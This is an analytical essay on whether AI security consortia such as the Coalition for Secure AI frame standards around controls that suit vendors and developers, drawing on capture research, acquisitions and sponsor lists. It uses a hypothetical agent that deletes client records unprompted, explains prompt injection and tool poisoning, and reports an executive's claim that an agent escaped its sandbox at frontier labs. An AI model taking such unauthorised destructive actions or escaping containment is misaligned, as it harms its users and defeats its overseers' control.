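# Frontier developers' and security vendors' interests in security-framed AI standards

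## What security-framed standards are and how to test whose interests they serve

An AI standard is a document that sets out how organisations should build, buy or run AI systems. Some standards come from formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts. Others come from consortia, which write shared guidance, tools or specifications and are usually funded by their member companies. Since 2023, AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and security companies have set up several consortia on AI security, including the Coalition for Secure AI. Consortium guidance is voluntary, but it can become a de facto standard if customers, auditors or suppliers expect companies to follow it.

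Much of this guidance is security-framed, meaning that it describes AI risk as attack, leakage, tampering or unauthorised action and recommends controls to address it. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can install and an auditor can check, such as an access limit, a log or an input filter. A behavioural safety commitment, by contrast, is an undertaking about what a model may do or be able to do, with consequences for the model's training or release if it doesn't comply.

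The companies that pay for the consortia may have tilted the guidance towards controls and away from commitments that would limit how they develop models. Showing this requires separate evidence for three claims: that a consortium's scope is narrow, that its members gain from the narrow scope, and that the gain explains the scope. People who argue about this tend to run the claims together, but a scope can be narrow, and profitable for members, for reasons unrelated to the profit.

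### One deletion, two remedies

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools with some autonomy, to sort invoices on a shared drive. The drive fills up and the agent deletes a folder of client records, though nobody told it to delete anything. The firm is a deployer, an organisation that uses or builds on a model that another company trained. The company that trained the model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models.

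A security-framed standard for this case would have the firm restrict the agent's permissions, so that it could read and move files but not delete them, and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. It might also have a person approve any destructive command. Under a behavioural commitment, the developer would have to act instead. It might commit that, in tests on tasks like this one, its model will take destructive actions outside its instructions no more than a stated number of times per thousand, and that it will withhold or retrain any model that exceeds this limit.

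The two remedies burden different parties. Tightening permissions means the firm pays for some configuration work and perhaps a product, while retraining the model causes the developer a delay that affects all its customers. Tight permissions protect this firm whichever model it uses, including a badly tested one, but they leave the model's tendency in place for the next customer with looser settings. Retraining reduces the tendency for everybody, though probably not to zero, so a prudent firm would want tight permissions anyway. As engineering measures, the two work well together and compete only when people treat one of them as enough.

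Many failures fall under both headings. The deletion was an unauthorised action and also something the model did. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent reads, fits both too. Planting the text is an attack, and the model's tendency to obey it is a trait that training can change. Other examples are an agent that sends confidential data to an outsider or works around its own access limits, and a model that picked up a hidden fault from tampered training data.

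Other failures involve only security or only the model's behaviour. If a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from a server, that is a security failure unrelated to the model's behaviour. A model breaches no permission if it gives a paying, properly logged-in user workable instructions for a weapon, or misleads its user about the work it has done. A standard confined to security leaves out the last two cases. For the overlapping failures, the label is little help, and one has to look at which remedy a standard requires and who must provide it.

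### The argument from interest, and four rivals

The argument that members' interests shape these standards starts with the fact that companies pay a consortium's dues and lend it the people who write its drafts. Even in formal standards bodies, few people do the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a civil society organisation that tracks corporate lobbying, quotes an officer of one national AI standards committee who said that at most five people actually write the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told the investigators that the work often begins with an empty page, so whoever already has a company policy can determine how the standard approaches the subject.

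Next, the founding members set the consortium's scope in its charter, which also states its purpose and planned work. They then choose among possible duties within that scope. A security vendor, which sells products or services to protect computer systems, gains from a duty that customers can meet by buying something. A frontier developer gains from a duty it can pass on to its customers and loses from one that holds back a model. So both can settle on controls, for different reasons. Finally, customers and auditors come to treat the guidance as a full account of what safe AI requires, and the case for behavioural duties weakens even though no one has argued against them.

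There is some evidence for the step about passing duties on, though it concerns legislation rather than consortia. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked AI policy experts what a law shaped to suit industry would look like. One expert described a law that moves requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the producers of such models wanted this from the European Union's AI Act.

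One weakness in this argument is that a developer whose models do well in tests could gain from a strict behavioural standard that its rivals would fail. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want regulation to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to meet the same standard. If that motive is strong, self-interest would push some developers towards behavioural rules. But the motive may be rare. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a centralised government regulator for AI, says the technology industry has seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep competitors out.

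Four other explanations would account for much the same narrow documents. One is division of labour. A security body may leave model behaviour alone because another body, perhaps with the same members, works on it. Another is that security practice is more mature. Organisations have restricted permissions and kept logs for decades, whereas methods for predicting how a model will act in untested situations are new and disputed. A committee that wants to publish something usable within a year will therefore start with the established security practices.

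Customer demand could also lead to a security framing. A bank that wants to run an agent next quarter can change its own permissions but cannot retrain the model, so it asks for guidance on the part it can change. Government pressure could have the same effect. If ministries and procurement offices ask for security, a consortium that wants officials to take up its work will write about security.

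All of these can be true at the same time as the argument from interest. It helps to find cases where they lead to different predictions.

### Five tests

There are five questions to ask of any consortium. Does its charter leave out model behaviour? Do its publications place duties on deployers or developers? Do the controls it recommends match products that its members sell? Do those members resist behavioural duties elsewhere? Did the consortium adopt its security framing before governments asked for it?

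| Test | Members' interest | Division of labour | Mature security practice | Customer demand | Government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter leaves out behaviour | Yes, and members resist adding it | Yes, and another working body covers it | Yes at first; scope widens as tests of behaviour improve | Yes, if buyers ask only about security | Yes, in the terms officials use |
| Who carries the duties | Deployers, even for faults only a developer can mend | Whoever can apply the control | Whoever runs the system, developers included | Both, since buyers also want promises from suppliers | Whomever the law or purchasing rule names |
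| Controls match members' products | Closely, with free alternatives missing | Loosely | They match long-established tools, whoever sells them | They match what buyers already use | They match official catalogues |
| Same companies resist behavioural duties elsewhere | Yes | No, they accept them in the other forum | Only where the tests are poor | No clear prediction | They follow the government's line |
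| Framing came before government demand | Yes | Either | Often | Either, but after buyers' requests | No |

The charter is the easiest evidence to check, but it does the least to distinguish between the explanations, because it shows only that the scope is narrow and all of them predict the omission. A record of what happened when somebody proposed widening the scope would be more informative. The distribution of duties is also more informative than the charter. Buyers would be unlikely to request guidance that gives tasks only to themselves, so guidance that places many duties on deployers and few on developers fits poorly with the customer-demand explanation.

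Whether the recommended controls match products that members sell helps show whether members gain from the guidance. On its own, a match is weak evidence of anything more, since people who know a field tend to work for firms that sell in it. It is more telling if the guidance also omits controls that are free or that only non-members sell.

The best evidence of a company's motive is how it behaves in other forums. If it accepts behavioural duties there that have real consequences for its releases, the argument that it is acting from self-interest is much weaker. If it fights such duties everywhere, a division of labour between forums is no longer a believable explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) accuses technology companies of calling for regulation in public while privately resisting any regulation of foundation models, the large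 models on which other products are built. It also reports that 66 per cent of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023, up to November, were with corporate interests, against 56 per cent over 2019–22. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* covers a later report, by the same organisation and LobbyControl, on efforts to weaken the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Both organisations campaign on the subject, and meeting counts measure access, so a company's own written submissions are better evidence of what it asked for.

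Dates are better evidence against the government-pressure explanation than for it. If a consortium chose its security framing before officials asked for it, the request did not cause the choice, though the members may have anticipated the request. If officials asked first, the companies may still have lobbied them to ask. An early choice is equally consistent with the maturity explanation and the argument from interest, so timing does not help decide between those two.

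### How companies choose a standards body

Economists have studied the choice of forum directly. Lerner and Tirole, in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006), treat a standards body as a certifier. A company with a technology to promote, the sponsor, picks among certifiers that differ in how sympathetic they are to it. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model compactly. Users who adopt the technology get a benefit

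$$U = a + b + c$$

where $a$ is the strength of the proposal, which everybody knows, $b$ is quality that neither the sponsor nor the users can observe, and $c$ is the size of the concessions the sponsor makes to users, such as free licences for its patents. The sponsor's profit $\pi(c)$ falls as concessions grow.

The game has three stages. The sponsor chooses a body and a concession. The body then learns $b$ and endorses the technology if

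$$a + b + c + \alpha\,\pi(c) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to the sponsor's profit. Users see the endorsement and adopt if they still expect to benefit, that is, if

$$a + c + E\left[\,b \mid b \ge -(a + c + \alpha\,\pi(c))\,\right] \ge 0.$$

A body with a high $\alpha$ endorses technologies of lower hidden quality, so its endorsement is weaker evidence of quality. That evidence is enough for a sponsor with a strong proposal, but a sponsor with a weak one has to convince doubtful users by going to a stricter body and conceding more. In the solution, sponsors with stronger proposals (higher $a$) therefore choose friendlier bodies and make smaller concessions.

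To test this, Chiao and colleagues built a database of nearly 60 standards bodies from websites, records, surveys and interviews. The more sponsor-friendly bodies did demand weaker concessions, even after the researchers controlled for industry. Sponsor-friendliness was also correlated with the maturity of the technical sub-field, which they used as a proxy for the attractiveness of the standard. The link between sponsor-friendliness and concessions was stronger in sub-fields where many bodies competed.

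For AI security, the study supports the premise that companies choose a forum with their own profit in mind. But it also predicts that a good standard in a mature field will end up at a sponsor-friendly body without any deception, which makes it harder for a critic to treat that friendliness as a sign that something is wrong. The study is also about patents and licensing terms, not which risks a body covers. Its basic model includes a sponsor, a certifier and users who are free to decline. It leaves out bystanders harmed by an AI model that a user has willingly adopted, and behavioural commitments exist partly to protect them.

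### What the research on capture has counted

The worst case is usually called regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This definition excludes bad policies that industry did not influence and good policies that industry successfully lobbied for.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans: congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Interviewees named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy (mainly lobbying) in 13, influence over academia in 10, and information management in 9.

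The worry about security framing is a worry about agenda-setting. The former congressional staffer thought that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than officials do, and a British expert added that this shuts out groups with a stake in the politics of the issue. Several interviewees also thought private standards bodies were open to capture because industry can send more people. But the paper's examples of agenda-setting include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Companies can therefore set agendas with behavioural commitments as well as with security guidance, so signs of agenda-setting in a security consortium would not show that security was the self-serving choice.

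Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point, and the paper warns against saying so. Its sample was small and not random, and it counts how often experts mentioned a channel, not what the channel achieved. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, using newer material. They defined 27 patterns of corporate capture, looked for them in 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025, and found 249 cases. Narratives that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. Because this method relies on press coverage of summits and legislative battles, it is likely to miss influence on the drafting of a consortium's guidance, which mostly happens with little publicity.

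### Why a corporate majority does not settle it

*Bias baked in* provides the count closest to standards work. It covers JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC that writes the technical standards for the AI Act. The committee publishes no list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who claimed to take part. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) represented academia and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete, since it relied on self-reporting and the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200.

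The European Commission cited a different result in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. In a questionnaire that a committee task group launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two results may not contradict each other. Without the consultancies, corporations account for 38 per cent of the 143, so the corporate majority depends on counting consultants as industry. The Commission's reply does not define "independents", and some consultants may have described themselves that way. Outsiders cannot check, because the questionnaire's results are on a closed platform and the Commission holds no official statistics. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho,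 acknowledged the efforts at inclusiveness but still counted the committee's composition and minutes among the open issues.

Even if the 55 per cent figure is right, it does not settle whose interests the standards serve. National standards organisations, not individual experts, vote on drafts, although companies also sit on the national committees, and industry has more than half the seats on the French one. Corporate members also want different things. More than half of those in the sample came from European companies, in industries as different as telecoms and medical devices, and a medical device maker that builds on someone else's model has strong reason to want duties placed on the developer. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, argue more generally that standards come out of conflict and compromise between interests and do not inevitably serve a single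 cause.

The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know the industry, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the dominant companies supplying this knowledge have a stake in the outcome. Both points seem right, so counting industry participants cannot show whether they are there for their expertise or to serve their own interests.

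A committee's output is better evidence of whose interests it serves than its membership is, and JTC 21 is one example. An expert active in both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the Act's requirement for quality management. The Commission found the standard unsuitable, in part because ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee went through the text line by line and kept what fitted. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that delay suited the big companies. Still, the companies lost the main point even though, by the critics' count, business had a majority on the committee. A public authority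 could refuse to recognise the committee's standard, whereas a consortium can publish voluntary guidance without such recognition.

Moss and Carpenter observe in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that every regulatory decision favours somebody, which makes it easy to conclude that the winner must have captured the regulator. They give the example of the US Federal Radio Commission, which refused in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers commonly attributed this to incumbent stations that wanted to shut out competitors. When Moss and a co-author examined the record, they found no evidence of improper pressure, and they found that listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception. On complex issues, outcomes may also favour industry because officials depend on companies for specialised information,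 even though the officials are pursuing the public interest.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured only if it moves away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A membership list cannot show that intent or action.

Even proof of intent would not show how much harm the capture did. Moss and Carpenter write $B$ for the benefits of a regulation, $K$ for its costs and $C$ for what capture takes away. Capture is strong if it makes the rule not worth having, which happens when $B - K - C$ falls below $\eta$, the cutoff at which one would prefer something else. Otherwise it is weak, and the rule is worse than it could be but still better than none. Their framework is for public regulation, but it applies reasonably well to a consortium's guidance. Advice to restrict agents'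 permissions may save many client records even if vendors wrote it to sell permission software. The loss would then be the commitments that developers never had to make, which is much harder to measure than the loss of a deleted folder.

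## Who sells AI security products and what standards do for their sales

Security vendors, cloud providers and frontier developers can all profit from security-framed standards, though often at one another's expense. Only the developers save money directly when a standard leaves out behavioural commitments, because they would have to hold back or retrain models to meet such commitments. Vendors and cloud providers gain from the controls that a standard includes.

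### What each group gains

Guidance that tells deployers to filter model inputs gives filter vendors a reason to approach every deployer. Vendors can therefore be expected to favour long standards, especially ones whose requirements a customer can't meet with free software or a change of settings. When the Coalition for Secure AI (2024) announced new sponsors that September, some of them said what they hoped to gain. Ian Swanson, chief executive of the vendor Protect AI, wanted to "help shape the development of frameworks and standardized MLSecOps processes", meaning routines for building security into machine learning work. An executive at Zscaler, another vendor, expected the partnership to help it deliver security products to customers. These press-release quotes show that vendors saw a business reason to join, but they are weak evidence of what anyone did in a working group.

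A security vendor can want more controls without wanting fewer behavioural commitments. If a developer held a model back for six months because it failed a test, a filter vendor would lose little at first, and might even sell the test. Vendors do benefit indirectly from quick releases. Nikesh Arora, who runs the large security vendor Palo Alto Networks, told investors in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that each new deployment of a model adds infrastructure and data to protect. A rule that slowed releases would slow that growth too. Vendors also have some interest in models staying unreliable, since customers would need fewer filters if training made models immune to hidden instructions.

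Cloud providers can build a control into their hosting and charge more to customers who turn it on to satisfy an auditor. They also benefit from a clear division between their own duties and the customer's. Cloud contracts usually make the provider responsible for the data centre and the underlying software, and the customer responsible for accounts, permissions and data. If an AI standard divides duties the same way, an accounting firm whose AI agent deletes client records is responsible for the agent's permissions, even if the provider also hosts the model.

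Bundling hurts independent vendors, who would prefer a standard that requires more than the host's built-in settings. But vendors are also the hosts' customers, and one with large hosting commitments can't treat the cloud companies simply as rivals. In its accounts for the quarter to October 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported about $6.4 billion in cloud hosting purchases that it could not cancel, spread over the following years.

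Security-framed standards mainly help frontier developers win the trust of large customers. A bank will buy agents more readily if it can show its auditor recognised guidance on running them. Developers also want to stop thieves copying their model weights, and the coalition's scope includes model theft. Protecting weights costs developers money, so these standards burden them too. But developers would have good reason to pay for that protection even without a standard, and a behavioural commitment could cost them far more.

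A security vendor sells more filters if customers doubt that a model can resist attack, while the model's developer wants them to believe that it can. A developer may also object to a required filter that slows its product or blocks ordinary requests. All three groups would probably find it easiest to agree on a duty for deployers, who pay whichever company supplies the control. But deployers also take part in these bodies. PayPal, a founding sponsor of the coalition, would have reason to resist a standard that placed every duty on companies like itself.

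### What buyers paid, and who was a sponsor

Established companies have bought many AI security startups. The six deals below are among the best known. The last column shows which party the coalition named as a sponsor in its September 2024 announcement.

| Buyer and target | Date | Price | Named sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Wiz | Agreed March 2025, closed March 2026 | $32 billion | Both |
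| Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI | Closed July 2025 | $634.5 million | Protect AI |
| Cisco and Robust Intelligence | Announced August 2024 | Undisclosed | Cisco |
| Check Point and Lakera | Agreed September 2025, closed by the end of the year | About $190 million, net cash | Neither |
| Snyk and Invariant Labs | Announced June 2025 | Undisclosed | Invariant Labs |
| OpenAI and Promptfoo | Announced March 2026 | Undisclosed | OpenAI |

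The largest acquisition, Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, is the least informative about AI security. Google (2025) described Wiz as a cloud security platform and said it was buying the company to improve cloud security and to meet customers' wish to use several clouds at once. Çıtak (2026), in *Google completes its largest-ever acquisition with $32 billion Wiz deal*, reported that Wiz had passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Most of that business would exist without any AI standard, so including the $32 billion in a total for "AI security" inflates that total.

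The other five targets specialised in AI. Protect AI's price comes from Palo Alto Networks' (2025) annual report, and Lakera's from Check Point's (2026) February results. Press estimates can be inaccurate. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gave a price for Lakera over 50 per cent above the figure Check Point later reported. SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI* repeated an estimate of $650–700 million, which is above the price in Palo Alto's filing but may have been a reasonable guess at the total of cash and share awards. Palo Alto paid $607.4 million in cash and issued $106.5 million of share awards to replace those that staff already held, about $714 million in all, but counted only $27.1 million of the awards in the price. Check Point's figure is also for net cash and may leave out similar awards.

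Only a pre-sale valuation is available for Promptfoo, and reporters using the same PitchBook database disagree about it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million, while Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million.

Six of the twelve companies were named as sponsors in the announcement, and five of the six deals involved at least one of them. These counts only roughly measure membership at the time of each deal, because the announcement came about a month after the Cisco deal and nearly 18 months before OpenAI's. It was also not presented as a complete list of founding sponsors, and companies could join later or belong to other consortia.

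Vendors outside the coalition can also profit from its work, because its guidance is public and they can quote it to customers without paying dues. If Check Point sells more of Lakera's software because a consortium recommended that kind of software, the sales would not be evidence that Check Point had any part in the recommendation. Members also get a say in the wording, such as whether a general precaution is enough or a customer needs a particular check that a member's product performs.

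A sponsor list can also omit commercial ties. IBM, a founding sponsor, sold part of its QRadar security business to Palo Alto in August 2024. Palo Alto agreed to pay $500 million in cash, plus further payments that depend on customers entering new transactions up to June 2028. It valued these further payments at $648.9 million when the deal closed. They concern general security monitoring and have no special link to AI, but IBM still earns money from certain sales by Palo Alto, which is not on the 2024 list.

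Income from AI security is still small. Arora said that Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto's set of AI security products, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters and had more than 800 customers, or roughly $125,000 per customer. He called it the fastest-growing product in the company's history, but it accounts for only about 1 per cent of the $9.1 billion in recurring revenue from the newer products that Palo Alto groups as "next-generation security". Any motive Palo Alto has to influence AI standards therefore comes mostly from expected sales.

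Those expectations come from interested parties. On the same call, Arora said that AI was enlarging the market for network security and that buying one unified platform was the only viable strategy for a modern company. He said his researchers had simulated an AI-driven attack in under 30 minutes, while the industry takes four days to respond and customers of one Palo Alto product take under ten minutes. The numbers may all be correct, but the company selling the faster response also chose the comparison. Market forecasts from consultancies that sell advice on AI security need the same caution. The accounting and consulting firm EY joined the coalition as a sponsor in the same announcement as Protect AI. Acquisition prices are stronger evidence because the buyer actually paid them, but they also reflect what the buyer hoped to earn.

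### From prompt injection to a sale

Prompt injection is a useful example of how a risk on a published list can lead to a customer's order. One remedy is runtime filtering, in which software inspects a running model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack.

Several things would have to happen for a standard to produce a sale. A consortium might list prompt injection as a risk, and it or another body might then recommend filtering. A bank's purchasing department would then add a question about filtering to the form its suppliers must complete, and a software supplier without a filter would buy one so that it could answer yes.

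The Coalition for Secure AI put prompt injection in its published scope in 2024. There is also evidence that companies sell the remedy. Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025) describes Guardrails, an Invariant product that adds a layer of security around a model or agent. Palo Alto's quarterly accounts list "AI Runtime Security" as one of five parts of Prisma AIRS, alongside tools such as red teaming (staged attacks to find weaknesses). The $100 million in recurring income is for all of Prisma AIRS, so it is only an upper limit on the recurring income from runtime protection.

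The steps in between are much less certain. Listing a risk is not the same as recommending a filter, and we can't tell from sales totals what buyers asked on their purchasing forms. Strong evidence would be a tender that cited a consortium's guidance and required a filter, followed by a bidder that lacked one ordering it. Outsiders would rarely see such a case, because completed questionnaires usually stay between buyer and supplier.

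Arora attributed demand to agents that work without direct supervision, models that can find and exploit software flaws, and the spread of open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. None of these causes depends on standards. Investors may find customers' fear of attackers more appealing than their fear of auditors, but his account still fits the customer-demand explanation at least as well as the argument from interest. OpenAI (2026) came closer to the questionnaire step when it announced the Promptfoo deal. It named compliance, along with security and evaluation, as a "foundational requirement" for companies that use agents, and said these companies need clear records for oversight. That suggests buyers have rules to satisfy, though it leaves open whether a consortium wrote any of them.

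Products and standards may also develop together. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) says Invariant was spun off from ETH Zurich in 2024 and was early to develop safeguards against tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection that hides instructions in the description of a tool an agent uses. Knowles's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to boost AI-native app security* (2025) describes the company as known for shaping security standards for agents. The coalition had named Invariant as a sponsor by September 2024, and Snyk bought it nine months later. Snyk's chief executive said customers could now get protection from current and emerging threats on a single platform (Snyk, 2025). So one small company studied the attacks, built the safeguards and had a reputation for work on standards. Its people may have been the best qualified to do all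 of this, but they were also well placed to describe the problem in a way that suited their product, and the public record does not show whether they did.

### Frontier developers as sellers

OpenAI, a frontier developer, gained a security product of its own by buying Promptfoo. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), Promptfoo's platform helps companies test AI applications for prompt injection, data leakage and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions). OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) presents the deal as part of a push to help corporate customers reduce the risks of using AI software.

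OpenAI now has a security vendor's interest in standards as well as a developer's. If a standard required deployers to test their agents and keep records, a customer might comply by using a feature of the OpenAI platform it already pays for. Independent testing companies could then lose business. The customer might also lose an independent check, because it would be testing agents built on OpenAI's platform with a tool that OpenAI owns.

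Promptfoo also blurs the line between security and behaviour. It began as an open-source framework for evaluating prompts and model behaviour, and OpenAI said that companies need systematic ways to test how agents behave. Developers can evidently make money by selling behavioural tests as security. These tests differ from behavioural safety commitments in what happens after a failure. A customer whose agent fails can change its settings or keep it out of service, but selling the test does not commit OpenAI to retraining or withholding the underlying model. A developer can therefore favour more behavioural testing and still oppose commitments that would bind its own releases.

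Google has all three interests because it trains frontier models, runs a cloud business and, since March 2026, has owned the security company Wiz. CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition* reports that Google intends to build a unified security platform while continuing to support Wiz customers on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. That promise should limit bundling for now. Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026) notes that competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere cleared the deal without conditions, but merger reviews concern competition between products and have little to do with influence over standards. Google and Wiz sponsored the coalition separately in 2024, but Google now has to settle any conflict among its model, hosting and security businesses internally.

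Developers can also sell access to models that are good at finding security flaws. In August 2026 Palo Alto expanded a service that uses such models to test customers' systems for weaknesses. Arora said his company was the first certified commercial partner for Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Certification implies that Anthropic has some control over who builds services on the model. That control has a sound safety reason, since attackers could also use the model to find flaws, but it also makes access more valuable to the companies that get it.

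This arrangement suggests that developers can profit even while limiting their models. Restricting a model because of what it can do is close to a behavioural safety commitment, but the developer can still sell to approved partners. A limit that stopped all sales would be a harder test of its willingness to lose revenue.

Palo Alto also sells to frontier AI labs. Arora named them, along with governments and new cloud companies, among a growing group of buyers that had placed several orders worth at least $1 million each in the latest quarter. Because Palo Alto sells protection to some developers and builds a service on their models, it has a reason not to press for duties that developers dislike, but the sales do not show that it has held back for that reason.

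### When the risk is real

Prompt injection is a real attack whether or not anyone sells a filter for it. Critics sometimes infer that vendors invented the risk because they profit from it, but a seller can benefit from a real risk. Smoke-alarm makers, for example, want building codes to require alarms, and house fires are a real danger. Vendors' commercial interest is a reason to check their estimates of the risk and whether their products work. Sales figures can't settle either question, because they count purchases rather than the attacks a product stopped.

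Arora told investors that rogue agents had compromised environments at several frontier labs during the summer of 2026. He said one agent had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and exploited weaknesses because nobody had properly restricted its access. He called this "a fundamental identity crisis for the enterprise", meaning a failure to control which people and programs may do what. He then presented Idira, Palo Alto's product for controlling such access, as the answer. Idira is the new name for CyberArk, a company that Palo Alto agreed in July 2025 to buy for about $25 billion.

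Tighter access would probably have limited the damage, so the product may well be useful. But, as with the deleted folder, the developer could also retrain the model, and Palo Alto sells nothing comparable for that. Vendors can't be expected to advertise remedies they don't offer. The omission would matter more if a consortium's guidance described the same kind of escape as purely a failure of access control and didn't recommend that developers do anything about the model.

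## Charter, sponsors and votes in the Coalition for Secure AI

Many of the companies in these deals also help fund the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which launched on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual policy conference in the United States. Two Google security executives, Adkins and Venables (2024), wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had worked over the previous year to bring the coalition together. OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body, hosts the project. Formal standards bodies later approve many OASIS standards, and some government purchasing rules refer to them, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). CoSAI's sponsors can vote to put its guidance through the same process.

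### What the charter covers and leaves out

CoSAI's founding document, the *OP Charter* of July 2024, sets a scope that is "broad by design". It covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, with the aim of reducing AI-specific security risks such as model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection. The charter also lists several attacks on privacy. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In model inversion and gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs private information from a model's outputs or from its updates during training.

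One item on the list, "scaled abuse prevention", is a safeguard rather than a risk, and the charter doesn't define it. It probably refers to stopping people from using an AI service for large-scale fraud or spam.

The charter excludes misinformation, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), hateful or abusive content, bias, the generation of malware and phishing content, and "other topics in the domain of content safety". A model can produce most of these without anyone attacking it, and the main remedy for several of them is to change the model.

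The boundary of the charter's scope is untidy. Sending phishing messages in bulk looks like scaled abuse, which is in scope, but a model that writes them is out of scope. One of CoSAI's three original workstreams, as it calls its working groups, helps defenders decide what to spend on countering the offensive cyber capabilities of AI models. CoSAI could therefore also advise a hospital on surviving malware that a model wrote, but the charter would not cover advising the developer on how to stop the model from writing it. CoSAI has since blurred this boundary a little. Its *Mission and Scope* web page lists recommendations for preventing abuse of public language models among the same workstream's planned outputs.

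Models that pursue unintended goals appear on neither list. The accounting firm's agent produced no hateful or false content when it deleted the client records, so the "content safety" exclusion doesn't obviously apply. The deletion doesn't match any of the listed attacks either, but those attacks are only examples, so CoSAI could treat it as a security risk without amending anything. CoSAI took a step in that direction by adding a fourth workstream on secure designs for agents, which covers threat models, design patterns and infrastructure. Advice on what developers should train agents not to do would be harder to include.

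### Who sponsors CoSAI

OASIS Open (2024) named 14 founding sponsors at the launch of the Coalition for Secure AI, split into premier and general tiers. Two months later, the coalition announced 20 more.

| Date | Premier sponsors | General sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, July 2024 | Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal | Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI, Wiz |
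| Additions, September 2024 | EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro, Zscaler | Security specialists: Cranium, Cyware, Fr0ntierX, HiddenLayer, Invariant Labs, Lasso Security, Legit Security, Styrk AI, TrojAI. Others: Blinder, Dell Technologies, Harvey, Logitech, Mozilla, Thomson Reuters, VE3 |
| Full premier list, January 2026 | EY, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro, Zscaler | Not in the announcement |

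OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) shows that by July 2025 Palo Alto Networks and Snyk had joined the premier tier and Intel had left. Palo Alto, which was not on the 2024 lists, was therefore paying for CoSAI in the month it completed its purchase of Protect AI. Neither company was on the premier list in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), published on 27 January. Palo Alto may have moved to the cheaper tier. Meta was on the January list a week before OASIS Open formally announced that it had joined.

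Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, three of the ten, sell little besides security products. The count of security vendors rises to six if it includes Google, IBM and Microsoft, which sell security products alongside much larger businesses. EY sells security advice, and Meta, NVIDIA and PayPal make their money mainly in other ways.

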